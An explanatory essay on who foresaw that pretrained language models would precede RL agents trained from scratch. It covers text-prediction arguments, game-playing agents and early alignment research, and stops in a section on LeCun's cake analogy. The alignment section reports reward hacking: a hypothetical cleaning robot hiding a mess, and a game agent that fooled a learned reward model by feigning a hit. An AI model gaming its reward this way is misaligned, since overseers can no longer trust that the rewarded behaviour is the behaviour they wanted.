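# Who foresaw that pretrained language models would come before reinforcement-learning agents

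## The two routes to general AI, and what counts as foresight

In the second half of the 2010s, much of the best-known progress in artificial intelligence came from programs that learned to play games. Many researchers expected general AI, a system able to do most of the intellectual work that people do, to come from the same method, reinforcement learning. They would reward a program for doing well in a game or a simulated world, and keep making the worlds richer. Others expected more from models that learn to predict text. The broadly capable systems in use in 2026 descend from the text models, and their developers applied reinforcement learning afterwards. Who foresaw that order matters because anyone who prepares for advanced AI has to guess which method will produce it.

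### How the two kinds of training work

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a system by trial and error, strengthening the actions that led to reward. An agent is a system that chooses sequences of actions in an environment to reach a goal. In the table-tennis video game Pong, for example, the agent receives the pixels on the screen and moves its paddle up or down, at first at random. When it happens to score a point, the training procedure makes the moves that preceded the point slightly more probable. After enough games, the agent learns to follow the ball with its paddle. OpenAI's *Universe* (2016), a software platform that gave agents a screen and a virtual keyboard and mouse, included a starter agent that scored +17 on a speeded-up Pong after an hour of training, on a scale from −21 to +21. Human players scored −11.

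Training from scratch means starting from random weights (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), with no earlier training on human text, images or play. AlphaZero, a program from Google's laboratory DeepMind, fits this definition. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero began with random moves and only the rules, and within 24 hours played chess, shogi and Go at a superhuman level. By contrast, DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), which played the strategy game StarCraft II, first learned to imitate human games. The Universe team also found it "extremely useful" to have agents copy recorded human play before switching to RL. Training strictly from scratch is one end of a range, and a forecaster who used the phrase in 2018 may have meant it more loosely.

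Pretraining is a first, large training phase on broad data, before any training for particular tasks. For a language model the data is text and the exercise is next-token prediction, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Given "She put the ice cream in the freezer so that it would", the model assigns a probability to every token it knows, and training then shifts the weights so that the token that really came next gets more of the probability. Nobody has to label anything, because the text contains the answers; hence the name self-supervised learning, though older papers call it "unsupervised". Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues, in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, the 2018 paper behind OpenAI's GPT-1, write the quantity that training maximises as

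L = Σᵢ log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁; Θ)

Here uᵢ is the i-th token of the text, k is the number of earlier tokens the model can use, and Θ stands for the model's weights.

Gwern Branwen, an independent essayist, explains how predicting text could teach a network more than spelling in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, which he wrote in 2020 after the release of GPT-3. He measures the error in bits per character, where a bit is the information in one toss of a fair coin. An untrained model has an error of 8 bits. Learning how often each letter and the space occur lowers it to about 5, and learning which words exist lowers it to between 3 and 4. Once the model learns which words tend to appear together, such as "Jefferson" and "Washington", the error falls below 3. At around 2, the sentences start to make sense, and somewhere between 1 and 2 the output sounds human for a few sentences at a time. People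 doing the same task reach roughly 0.7.

The predictions that remain in the gap are rare and hard, such as whether a character is still alive ten sentences later or what a freezer does to ice cream. Getting "he" and "she" right throughout improves prediction by less than 0.02 bits per character. The argument is therefore that a model can gain the last fractions of a bit only by acquiring something like understanding. Branwen admitted that this had never persuaded him beforehand. It felt to him like a magic trick, because the argument gave no estimate of how much text or computing power the last fractions would take, and they could have required more than exists.

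Fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained model, usually on far less data and for a narrower purpose. To build a program that sorts film reviews into favourable and unfavourable, a developer adds a small output layer to a pretrained network, then trains the network on thousands of reviews labelled by people. Radford and colleagues found that three passes over the labelled examples were enough for most of their tasks. Fine-tuning can also use RL, with rewards in place of labelled examples. The model writes an answer, a person or a program grades it, and RL makes answers like the highly graded ones more likely.

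### The two routes around 2020

Before the two methods were combined, their proponents had different ideas about where generality would come from. Those working on agents expected it to come from varied experience. OpenAI launched Universe with a thousand environments, including browser tasks and Flash games. Its goal was a single agent that could use what it learned there to master unfamiliar environments quickly, which "would be a major step towards general intelligence". Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, treated language as a later application. He told MIT Technology Review that the platform would yield a general-purpose learning algorithm, which developers could then apply to robotics, natural language processing "and whatever else". DeepMind put more emphasis on learning without human knowledge. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, described a long-standing ambition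 to reach superhuman performance "with no human input", because for some problems human knowledge is too expensive, too unreliable or unavailable.

On the text route, generality would come from what people had already written down. A network that predicts enough writing has to absorb some of the knowledge in it, and a developer can then adapt it to many jobs with little extra work. The GPT-1 team wrote of a universal representation that carries over to a wide range of tasks with little adaptation. In 2018 they had a modest version, trained on about 7,000 unpublished books.

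People moved between the two camps, and some plainly had hopes for both routes at once. Alec Radford, Tom Brown, Dario Amodei, Jack Clark and Sutskever are all credited on both Universe and the GPT-3 paper, which came three and a half years later. A person's employer is therefore weak evidence of what they believed.

The main events, in order:

- March 2016: DeepMind's AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in the world.
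- December 2016: OpenAI releases Universe.
- December 2017: AlphaZero masters three board games from random play.
- June 2018: OpenAI publishes GPT-1, which GPT-2 follows in February 2019.
- December 2018 to April 2019: AlphaStar beats a StarCraft II professional, and OpenAI Five beats the world champions at Dota 2.
- May 2020: OpenAI publishes the GPT-3 paper.
- November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT, a language model fine-tuned for conversation.
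- September 2024: OpenAI previews o1, a language model that RL has trained to reason at length before answering.
- 2025 and 2026: developers build agents that write software and operate computers by applying RL to language models.

### Skill came first in games, breadth in text

If the measure is peak skill at a difficult task, reinforcement-learning agents did come before pretrained language models. When AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, four years before GPT-3, language models were of little use to anybody.

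But the skill did not extend beyond the games used in training. In the Universe announcement, OpenAI classed AlphaGo as "Narrow AI" because it could beat you at Go, but you couldn't explain the rules of another board game to it and expect it to play you. AlphaZero went further by using one learning procedure for three games, but each game still needed its own trained network, and according to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), a network trained for chess cannot play Go well. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that OpenAI Five won its championship match with play restricted to 17 of the game's 117 playable characters.

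In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested a single network, GPT-3, on more than two dozen datasets without changing its weights. They stated each task in plain text, often with a handful of worked examples, such as a few English phrases with their French translations before a new phrase to translate. Results were uneven, and on some tests that compare two sentences GPT-3 did little better than guessing. But the same weights could translate, answer trivia questions, unscramble words and do three-digit sums. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) notes that GPT-2 mostly lacked this ability to take on tasks without specific training, so it is fair to say that breadth arrived in 2020.

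We should therefore judge forecasters by which route they expected to be the first to produce a single trained network competent at many different tasks, including ones it wasn't specifically trained for. A defender of the agent route might reply that all of GPT-3's tasks took text as input and produced text as output, and that acting in a changing environment is the harder part of intelligence. That's a reasonable reply, but it is a separate claim and should be scored separately.

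### Three claims that people run together

"Language models were the way to general AI" can mean at least three things.

- The *order claim*: broad competence will appear in pretrained language models before it appears in agents trained from scratch.
- The *foundation claim*: capable agents will come from applying reinforcement learning to pretrained models.
- The *sufficiency claim*: scaling up text prediction alone will reach human-level general intelligence.

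None of these claims entails another. If text models had arrived first but proved useless as a base for agents, the order claim would be true and the foundation claim false. The foundation claim has held up well. Andrej Karpathy, who worked on Universe, said in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*) that developers now train computer-using agents on top of a large language model, and that "you have to get the language model first".

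Sufficiency is the boldest of the three, and GPT-3's developers did not hold it. Brown and colleagues wrote in their section on limitations that "scaling pure self-supervised prediction is likely to hit limits". One reason they gave was that a useful assistant may need to take goal-directed actions rather than only make predictions, and one remedy they proposed was fine-tuning with RL. A critic who attacked sufficiency in 2020 was therefore agreeing with GPT-3's own developers.

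A forecaster can be right about some of these claims and wrong about others. Suppose that in early 2019 a forecaster named Marta predicts that text models will be the first systems to handle a wide range of tasks, and that they will make good search engines and writing aids. She expects machines that act to be trained in simulators, starting from random weights, with a language model attached at the end so that people can talk to them. She also says that predicting text alone will never produce human-level intelligence. Marta is right about the order but wrong about what agents would be built on. Her claim about text prediction alone hasn't been refuted, because developers added RL to their best models and so never tested it cleanly. An admirer could quote her first prediction as foresight, and a critic could just as fairly quote the one about simulators as a mistake.

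### Five tests of foresight

The usual way to grade forecasters is to compare the probabilities they stated with what happened. There is little here to compare. Branwen asked in 2020 whether anyone had predicted, quantitatively, that GPT-3's abilities would appear at the scale where they did, and answered "Not that I know of." Coarser tests have to do:

1. Did the author date the forecast and make it public at the time?
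2. Did it name the method? "More computing power will bring rapid progress" fits AlphaZero and GPT-3 equally well.
3. Did it exclude the rival route? Someone who expected great things from both language models and game-playing agents could hardly lose.
4. Did it give a reason, and did the reason prove correct?
5. Did the author act on it, with money, staff or years of work?

The fifth test is the least fair, because the head of a laboratory can commit a budget to a belief and a blogger can't. Failing it should therefore count less against a forecaster than failing the others. The fourth is the hardest to apply, because people disagree about why language models came first.

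A forecast can pass most of the tests and still be wrong. In *Issue 19* of his newsletter Import AI, Jack Clark (2016) used the launch of Universe to suggest that AI's new strategic battleground was "environments and computation, rather than static datasets". He worked at OpenAI and had helped with the launch. His statement is dated and public, and it explicitly favors training in environments over the rival approach. His employer had also put months of engineering behind the idea. But the statement was wrong about the order, because broad ability came from a static dataset, a very large collection of text. Clark still deserves more credit for clarity than someone who made no claim that could turn out wrong.

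OpenAI's reasoning behind Universe partly passes the fourth test. OpenAI saw that agents started from scratch, had to "twitch randomly" through tens of millions of trials, and carried nothing over to the next task, so they needed knowledge of the world that they could reuse. That diagnosis has held up well. But OpenAI expected agents to gain this knowledge by practicing on a great many games and websites. That approach failed, and pretraining on text supplied the knowledge instead.

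The first test mainly guards against hindsight. In the same interview with Patel, Karpathy called the years of RL on games "a misstep" and recalled that he had always been "a bit suspicious" of games as a path to general AI. He may well have been, but he said this in 2025, and the alternative he pursued at the time was an agent that learned to operate web pages by keyboard and mouse. He now says that project came "way too early" because the agent had no language model underneath it. His recollection is good evidence about why the agent route stalled, but it doesn't show that he predicted in 2016 that text would come first.

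## The case for agents trained from scratch

The researchers who worked on games had results between 2017 and 2019 that nobody working on text could match, though Karpathy now calls the game years a misstep. They also had a serious argument, which began with a definition of intelligence.

### Intelligence as success in many environments

In *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (2006), Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and his doctoral supervisor Marcus Hutter defined intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They thought this fairly mainstream, and in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) they listed other people's definitions that came close to it, among them "achieving complex goals in complex environments". What they added was a formula:

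Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect there. The sum covers every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward stays within a fixed limit. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the environment. Simpler environments count for more: one with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program about one in a million. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) explains that this weighting encourages agents to prefer simple explanations. It also concedes that the measure is purely theoretical and that nobody can apply it directly to a real agent.

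The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, a mathematical ideal that Hutter devised. Jan Leike, who wrote his doctoral thesis on AIXI under Hutter and then joined DeepMind, described it in the Future of Life Institute's *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike* (2019). AIXI runs every program that could be producing its observations, takes a weighted average of their predictions, and searches all possible sequences of actions for the one with the best long-run reward. Nobody can build AIXI, but Leike argued that if reinforcement learning is the right way to frame the problem of general AI, AIXI is proof that a solution can exist. He also found in his thesis that AIXI is not optimal in any objective sense, because its behaviour depends on which reference computer one uses to define it.

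In this framework Go, a video game and an office job are all the same kind of problem, with different environments and rewards. Someone who accepts that could reasonably choose to work on games. But the formula scores only what an agent achieves, not how it learned, so a pretrained language model with RL on top could score well, and AIXI itself is half predictor. Legg and Hutter also declined to include limits on time or computing power in their definition, calling the addition "either superfluous, or wrong". That may be right for a definition, but it omits much that matters to a forecast, because which method comes first depends heavily on how much time and computing power each one needs.

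### What prediction leaves out

Defenders of RL argued that prediction alone doesn't solve exploration, the search for useful new behaviour. A model that learns to predict a fixed collection of human games or writing never tries an action to see what happens, so it has little chance of discovering a strategy that nobody in the data has used.

Leike's example was AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol, which he said no human would have made. A system that only imitates people could not have found it. He also pointed out that useful work consists of sequences of decisions. Someone who looks something up and then writes an email chooses which sites to open, which links to click and which characters to type. He therefore called doing most of what a person can do with a mouse and keyboard "a very clearly scoped reinforcement learning problem", although he admitted that the reward is much less clear.

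Self-play could supply the experience that exploration needs, limited only by computing power, and it always gave a program an opponent of its own strength. Human records are finite, and *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, argued that even reliable records may limit what a program can learn from them. Their program AlphaGo Zero tested that idea directly.

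### AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero uses one neural network. Given a position, the network produces a probability for every possible move (p) and an estimate of who will win (v). The program then looks ahead, running 1,600 simulations from the position with the network as a guide, and this search gives a better set of move probabilities (π). It plays a move from those and carries on to the end of the game, which gives a result z of +1 or −1. Training adjusts the weights θ to reduce

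l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The squared difference penalises wrong estimates of the winner. The term with the logarithm penalises the network when its move probabilities differ from those of the search, and the last term keeps the weights small. The network thus learns to produce directly what previously took a search, so the next search starts from a better network and finds even better moves.

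Starting from random weights, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. After 36 hours it was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, which DeepMind had trained for months. After 72 hours it beat that version by 100 games to 0, using 4 of Google's specialised chips while the older version used 48.

Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to predict the moves of strong human players. It predicted 60.4% of them correctly and at first played better than the self-taught program. Within 24 hours the self-taught program was beating it, though it was still worse at predicting human moves. A longer run of 40 days and 29 million games produced a player that won 89 to 11 against AlphaGo Master, which used the same learning method but started from human games. Master also had hand-made features, so this comparison doesn't isolate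 the effect of human data.

Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017) quotes the computer scientist Satinder Singh, who took the result to suggest that systems based on RL can perform much better than systems that rely on human expertise. That was true for Go. But the program had the exact rules of the game, so it could simulate the consequences of any move without error, which is not possible for running a company or writing a letter. Its developers said that their approach applied most directly to zero-sum games in which both players see everything.

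### OpenAI Five and AlphaStar

Dota 2 was a step towards messier problems. Each team sees only part of the map, and a match takes about 20,000 decisions, against roughly 150 moves in Go. At an average step, the program chooses among 8,000 to 80,000 actions. Berner and colleagues trained their program, OpenAI Five, with an existing RL algorithm and a great deal of computing power. Training took 180 days, spread over ten months, and used about 770 petaflop/s-days, or around 7 × 10²² operations. The program played its current self in 80% of its training games and older versions in the rest.

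Many people doubted that RL could connect an action with a reward that arrives thousands of steps later. The OpenAI team measured this with the horizon

H = T / (1 − γ)

where T is the game time per decision, 0.133 seconds, and γ is the factor by which the agent discounts a reward for each step of delay. With γ at about 0.9993 the horizon is around three minutes. When the team resumed training with longer horizons, up to between 6 and 12 minutes, the agent won more often. That is decent evidence that the old algorithm could learn plans lasting several minutes.

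Days after its 2–0 win over the world champions in April 2019, OpenAI Five played the public for four days and won 99.4% of 7,257 games. Those wins include 3,140 games that the humans abandoned, but the rate is still about 99% without them. Twenty-nine teams won the other 42 games.

Although the program was trained from scratch, its developers helped it in several ways. They wrote rules for buying items, gave it tables of data about the game in place of the screen image, and added rewards for things like collecting resources. They also modified the network more than twenty times during training to keep up with changes in the game and their own code. Afterwards they trained a second agent from random weights on the final version of everything. It took two months and about a fifth of the computing power, and it won over 98% of its games against the original. So learning from random weights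 worked in Dota 2, and it worked better once people had got the environment right. The team made the bold suggestion that their methods could solve any continuous two-team, zero-sum environment that can run in hundreds of thousands of parallel copies, but very little paid work meets those conditions.

AlphaStar took on a harder task and did not start from random play. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues explain why in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2019). For example, an agent that has learned to fight with ground units will lose more often if it starts building aircraft and uses them badly, and random exploration is very unlikely to find the thousands of steps needed to build aircraft and use them well. The team therefore first trained the agent to imitate human games, and during RL penalised it for drifting too far from human play.

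The imitation stage achieved a lot by itself. DeepMind (2019) reported in January that an agent trained only by imitation beat the game's built-in "Elite" opponent in 95% of matches. The later version, when trained only by imitation, ranked above 84% of human players. RL then raised it above 99.8%, in the top "Grandmaster" league.

Plain self-play can cycle in StarCraft, with strategy A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. To prevent this, DeepMind trained a league of twelve agents for 44 days. Three main agents, one for each of the game's races, trained to beat every opponent. Three others played only against the main agents to expose their weaknesses, and the remaining six looked for weaknesses in the whole league. By the end, the league had produced almost 900 distinct players. DeepMind tested the final agents in 30 anonymous games for each race. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledged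 that these games could not show how the agents would fare against people who played them repeatedly to find their faults. Each race also had its own network, as DeepMind noted in its October announcement, so even for this one game the skill was split among three separate systems.

AlphaStar is mixed evidence for the agent route. RL succeeded on a harder game than Go, but AlphaStar used human data to solve the exploration problem that prediction was supposed to leave unsolved. AlphaGo Zero showed that human games can limit how well an agent learns to play, but in StarCraft they were more of a starting point, which the agents needed.

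### Universe as the way from one game to many

OpenAI built Universe on the premise that developers must train an AI system on the full range of tasks they expect it to do. By launch, the team had looked through more than 30,000 Flash games and built 80 small browser exercises, from clicking a particular button to replying to a contact in a simulated email program. It had also begun on harder exercises, such as finding a flight on a stored copy of a booking site. OpenAI wrote that future agents might complete Khan Academy lessons or do paid piecework on Amazon Mechanical Turk.

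OpenAI hoped to repeat the progress made on ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures on which error rates fell from 28% in 2010 to 3% in 2016. It promised a benchmark within weeks to measure whether skill in some tasks carries over to others. This was the right thing to measure, and outsiders might have seen the plan very differently if early agents had done well on the benchmark.

Two details in the December 2016 announcement already suggested problems with this approach. Only 100 of the 1,000 Flash games came with a reward. For the others, somebody had to work out how to tell whether the agent was succeeding, and the team had built a separate network to read scores off the screen. So the supply of experience was unlimited only in games whose score a program could read. On some of the browser tasks, RL also failed because random exploration rarely found the solution, while copying human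 demonstrations worked. The AlphaStar paper reported the same difficulty almost three years later.

### Irpan's criticism and the answer to it

Alex Irpan, who worked on RL for robots at Google, set out the problems in a February 2018 essay, "Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet". One of the best Atari-playing systems needed 18 million frames, or about 83 hours of play, to match typical human performance on games that most people pick up in minutes. Training was also unreliable. Irpan wrote that a 30% failure rate counts as working in RL, and three of his ten runs on a simple pendulum-balancing task failed, though the runs differed only in their random seed.

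Irpan also wrote that RL tends to succeed when experience is easy to generate in nearly unlimited amounts, self-play is possible, and the reward is clear and hard to game. Go meets all of these conditions, Dota 2 comes close, and most paid work meets none of them. OpenAI Five came later, but because Dota 2 nearly fits the conditions, it is weaker evidence against Irpan than it might seem.

One of Irpan's suggestions for improving the field has held up very well. He proposed using RL only as the final step, after supervised learning had given the system a reasonable starting point, and he cited the original AlphaGo as a precedent. This is close to the foundation claim. He didn't single out language models as the starting point, so he shouldn't get credit for predicting their role, but he did see that the random start was worth eliminating.

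In 2021, a year after GPT-3, David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton proposed in "Reward is enough" that maximising reward in a rich environment could be enough to produce most or all of the abilities we associate with intelligence, including perception, language and social skill. A squirrel that has to avoid hunger, for example, needs to see, remember where it hid its nuts and cope with other squirrels, so one simple goal can require many abilities. They argued that prediction helps a system understand its experience but gives it no principle for choosing actions, and they doubted that modelling large collections of text would be sufficient by itself.

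This is a good reply to the claim that RL could never produce general intelligence, but it doesn't address Irpan's complaint about how much experience RL needs. The four authors offered no guarantee on that. The hypothesis also doesn't require random starting weights. An agent could be pretrained on text, then maximise reward, and still be consistent with the hypothesis. Silver and Sutton took up a related argument in 2025, when RL was back in favour.

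### Was it the default in alignment research?

People who work on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what their users intend, had a practical reason to predict correctly how AI would be trained, because safety techniques for one kind of system may not suit another. Some of the main documents give less support than one would expect to the now common claim that people in the field took RL agents trained from scratch as the default.

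"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, discusses agents and rewards throughout. Its running example is a cleaning robot that might knock over a vase while hurrying, or cover up a mess to avoid seeing it. The section on safe exploration, or how an agent can try new things without causing damage, matters most for a system that starts out knowing nothing. But the concern about exploiting flaws in a reward applies to any system trained by RL, whatever it learned beforehand, and the section on unfamiliar inputs also covers ordinary classifiers.

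"Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling" (2018), by Leike, David Krueger and colleagues, centres on RL. People judge an agent's behaviour, a reward model learns to predict their judgements, and RL trains the agent on the predictions. In the 2019 interview, Leike described how this could go wrong in the Atari game Hero. The agent learned to stand next to a spider, begin to fire, and turn away, because the reward model rewarded it for a hit that never happened. People could correct the error by continuing to give feedback during training. For tasks too complex for a person to judge, such as designing a computer chip, Leike wanted to train helper agents that each check one aspect, such as how hot the chip gets. The examples come from work on game-playing agents, but no step in the procedure requires the agent to start from random weights. The 2018 paper also mentions unsupervised pretraining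 on existing video and prose as a way to use what people have already recorded.

In his 2020 report "AGI safety from first principles", Richard Ngo, who had worked at DeepMind, leaned away from the supposed default of training agents from scratch. He contrasted training a system directly on each task with training it on some tasks so that it generalises to others, and used GPT-2 and GPT-3 to illustrate the second approach. In a 2022 interview, AXRP's *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, he said that neural networks, RL and self-supervised learning all seemed likely to last, but he was much less sure how much structure developers would need to build in by hand.

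Other work named no training method. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in California, studied idealised agents in the tradition of AIXI, and the success of language models does little to strengthen or weaken its results. The proposal that most clearly depends on training agents from scratch is the first of eleven that Evan Hubinger surveyed in 2020. Developers would train agents in a simulated world that rewards cooperation and inspect what they had learned.

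The best evidence that agents trained from scratch were the default expectation comes from Leike, who has described it more than once. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), written while he was leading alignment work at OpenAI, he recalled that a few years earlier the path to general AI had looked like "training deep RL agents from scratch in a wide range of games". Such agents would have been trained to get high scores and known little about human values. In a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, he named Universe as the sort of environment he had meant. Agents might have become very clever at its games without understanding language or what people care about.

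He spoke more cautiously in 2019. Deep RL's success at Atari games and Go had convinced him that it "was going somewhere" and led him to move from theory to experiments. But when the interviewer asked how likely deep RL was to reach general AI, he replied, "I don't think anyone really knows whether that's the case or not." He advised taking the possibility very seriously and planning for it. That is a reason to work on RL agents even if one thinks the odds are middling, but his answer didn't mention training them from scratch.

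The later statements may still be accurate, since people often hold expectations they never publish, and Leike was describing a mood he had worked in for years. But his 2022 post argues for optimism, which looks better justified if the earlier outlook was bleak, so the post should carry less weight than what he said at the time. Judging by the documents, many alignment researchers expected advanced AI to be an agent shaped by reward, but far fewer took a position on how that agent would start out.

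Leike also knew in 2019 that OpenAI and Ought, a research non-profit, were taking a different approach. He said that much of the discussion there centred on question-answering systems and on fine-tuning language models. His own group had chosen to focus on agents.

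## The case that learning to predict text would come first

The argument for the language models that Leike mentioned in 2019 is much older than deep learning. A person has to know a great deal to guess the next letter of a text, so a machine that guesses equally well may have to know a great deal too. For most of its history, the argument was about what good prediction requires, and its proponents had little idea when a machine would predict that well.

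### Shannon's guessing game

Claude Shannon (1951), in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English*, measured how predictable English is by having a person guess a text letter by letter. The person chose from 27 symbols, the 26 letters and the space, and guessed again after each mistake. Given the preceding 100 letters, the person guessed correctly on the first try 80 times out of 100. Most mistakes came at the start of a word or syllable, where the text could continue in more ways.

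Shannon, who founded information theory, used the number of guesses to put limits on the entropy of English, which is the average number of bits per letter that the best possible predictor would need. A predictor that knows only the frequency of each letter needs about 4 bits. With 100 letters of context, Shannon put the figure between 0.6 and 1.3 bits, though he warned of considerable sampling error.

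Shannon credited his guesser with "an enormous knowledge of the statistics of the language", meaning its words, idioms, clichés and grammar. He didn't say that guessing required understanding the world, or make any claim about intelligent machines. But his figure of 1.3 bits per letter gave later writers a human score that a machine could try to beat.

### Compression as a test for AI

In *Text Compression as a Test for Artificial Intelligence* (1999), Matthew Mahoney proposed text compression as a target for AI research. A compression program gives shorter codes to text it predicts is more likely, so the best predictor is also the best compressor. Mahoney argued that completing "Roses are ___" takes the same knowledge of the world as answering "What are roses?", and that compressing English perfectly is therefore harder than passing Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries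 to pass for a person in a typed conversation.

Mahoney, in *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark*, which he last updated in 2009, explained how a predictor could hold such a conversation. Suppose a machine can compute the probability P of any string of text as accurately as people implicitly do. For a question q and a possible answer a, it can then calculate

P(a | q) = P(qa) / P(q)

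which is the probability of the question followed by that answer, divided by the probability of the question alone. If the machine picks its answers with these probabilities, it answers as a person would. This is a good description of how people came to use GPT-3 a decade later, by typing a question and letting the model continue. Mahoney was also making the sufficiency claim, although he limited it to AI that reads and writes text and to a model that predicts as well as people do.

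In 1999 compression programs were a long way from that. Mahoney ran seven of them on *Alice in Wonderland*, and the best needed 1.86 bits per character. He also scrambled a Thomas Hardy novel by swapping letters, words or phrases, and found that the better compressors made more use of grammar and meaning, which modestly supports his argument.

Mahoney was less consistent about timing. His *Ph.D. Dissertation Status*, a web page about his thesis, suggests that "the AI problem is close to being solved" and would take between 10⁸ and 10¹⁰ characters of training text. Twenty years later, GPT-2 learned from roughly 4 × 10¹⁰ characters and was still far from solving the problem. He was more careful in the benchmark essay, where he wrote "That is not known" about whether the benchmark would lead to AI. He also thought it an open question whether a program could learn a language model from unlabelled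 text alone.

The essay's forecast about method was half right. Mahoney wanted researchers to use faster processors and more memory as they became available, but to keep the text to one gigabyte. He feared that a program given a collection as large as Google's could count how often a sentence had occurred without learning the rules behind it. OpenAI later increased the text along with everything else, and its models became more general.

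### Cross-entropy, and how little understanding changes it

Compression and the training of language models use the same measure, cross-entropy. If P(x) is the true probability of the next token x, and Q(x) is the probability that a model gives it, the cross-entropy is

H(P, Q) = −Σₓ P(x) · log₂ Q(x)

This is the average number of bits per token needed to store the text using the model's predictions, and it is lowest when Q equals P. Nobody knows the true P for English, so developers average −log₂ Q over the tokens in an actual text and call the result the model's loss. Training GPT-1 to maximise its sum of log-probabilities amounts to minimising this average.

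In the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because the trophy is too large", a model that predicts the second "trophy" only from the fact that the writer has just mentioned two objects might give each a probability of 0.5. Encoding the word then takes −log₂ 0.5, or 1 bit. A model that has learned that a large object won't go inside a smaller one might give "trophy" a probability of 0.9, which reduces the encoding to 0.15 bits, about 0.85 bits fewer.

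If a word like this comes up once in 1,000 tokens, the average saving is 0.00085 bits per token, or about 0.03% of a loss of 3 bits per token. A developer who looked only at the loss would probably not notice the improvement. They also couldn't tell it apart from any other small gain, because a bit saved by knowing about trophies and suitcases lowers the loss exactly as much as a bit saved by knowing where Wikipedia puts its brackets.

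A forecaster therefore can't tell from a falling loss how close a model is to gaining useful abilities. No version of the argument before GPT-3 included the estimate of data and computing power that Branwen complained was missing.

### The Hutter Prize

Marcus Hutter and Legg had defined intelligence as success in many environments, and Hutter thought prediction was a large part of it. An agent that compresses its observations well can predict what will happen next, and it needs those predictions to choose good actions. In August 2006, he offered €50,000 to people who could compress a 100-megabyte extract of Wikipedia below the record of 18 megabytes, according to KurzweilAI's *Hutter Prize for Lossless Compression of Human Knowledge* (2006). In 2020, he raised the prize to €500,000 and enlarged the extract to a gigabyte.

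The prize's question-and-answer page, *Human Knowledge Compression Contest*, illustrates the argument with a passage about web documents from which Hutter removed twelve words. A program that matches patterns can fill several of the gaps by copying nearby words, but one gap comes just before a list of two types of reference, and the program needs some notion of counting to fill it with "two". Hutter wrote that a program able to restore missing text as well as a person should count as understanding the text as well as a person does. He also thought most people would agree that beating human performance on the Wikipedia file amounts to general AI.

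This idea was soon tested. According to the record table in the Hutter Prize's *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*, the best program needed 1.466 bits per character in March 2006 and 1.319 in May 2007. In *Text Compressor 1% Away From AI Threshold*, on the technology site Slashdot, Baldrson wrote that the next winner would probably reach the human range. Slashdot's *New Hutter Prize Awarded for Even Smaller Data Compression Milestone* describes Baldrson as part of the team that verifies the prize, so he was not a neutral observer, but his prediction was correct. In May 2009 the record fell to 1.278, just below Shannon's upper figure, but nobody had built anything like general AI.

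By September 2024 the record for the larger file was about 0.89 bits per character, well inside Shannon's range. The comparison is unfair, though, because Shannon's guessers saw only letters and spaces, while the Wikipedia file also contains capitals, punctuation, links and tables, some of which are harder to predict than prose and some much easier. The winning programs also save many of their bits in ways that have little to do with understanding. *The Hutter Prize* (Fraser, 2026) lists rearranging the data before compression and combining many different predictors among the programs' "practical hacks".

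In an April 2007 reply to Mahoney on a mailing list, Ben G (2007) accepted extreme compression as a test for advanced AI, but compared improving existing compressors to improving pogo sticks in the hope of reaching the moon. He correctly expected that it would take a different sort of architecture, although he didn't say which one.

The rules of the contest steered people away from the large neural networks that later made prediction work as a path to general AI. The size of the program counts towards the score, so a network that has to include billions of trained weights cannot win. Entrants may use only one processor core and no GPUs, the graphics chips on which most neural networks are trained. Hutter wanted to reward ideas over expensive hardware, and hoped that a good algorithm would do far more with a thousand times the resources. He notes that very large neural networks have compressed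 the Wikipedia files better than any winner, but are too slow to qualify. These networks learn as they go, so their weights need not be stored. Hutter expects entrants to improve the record by at most about 1% a year. The prize shows that he publicly backed prediction as a path to general AI, but not when he expected it to succeed.

### LeCun's cake

Yann LeCun, who then ran AI research at Facebook, made a different argument for prediction in a keynote at the NIPS machine-learning conference in December 2016. His comparison became famous. "If intelligence is a cake, the bulk of the cake is unsupervised learning", he said, as quoted in Synced's *Yann LeCun Cake Analogy 2.0*. Learning from human labels was the icing and reinforcement learning was the cherry. His slides for a talk a month later, LeCun (2017), in *A Path to AI*, gave the amount of information that the machine has to predict in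 each case:

| Kind of learning | What the machine predicts | Information per sample |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement (cherry) | One reward number, once in a while | A few bits, for some samples |
| Supervised (icing) | A category or a few numbers for each input | 10 to 10,000 bits |
| Unsupervised (cake) | Any part of the input from any other part | Millions of bits |

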